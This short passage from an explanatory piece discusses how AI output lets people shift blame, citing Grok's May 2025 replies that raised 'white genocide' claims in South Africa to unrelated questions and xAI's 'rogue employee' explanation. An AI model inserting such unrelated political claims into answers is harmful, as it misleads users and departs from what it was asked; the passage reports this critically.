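AI also lets people shift blame for what it produces. In May 2025, Grok brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, and xAI later blamed a "rogue employee", according to Storyboard18. The company's explanation may be true, but anyone who posts a song with a coded line can also say that the generator chose the words. The generator's provider could check the prompt, but the platform hosting the song normally has only the song.
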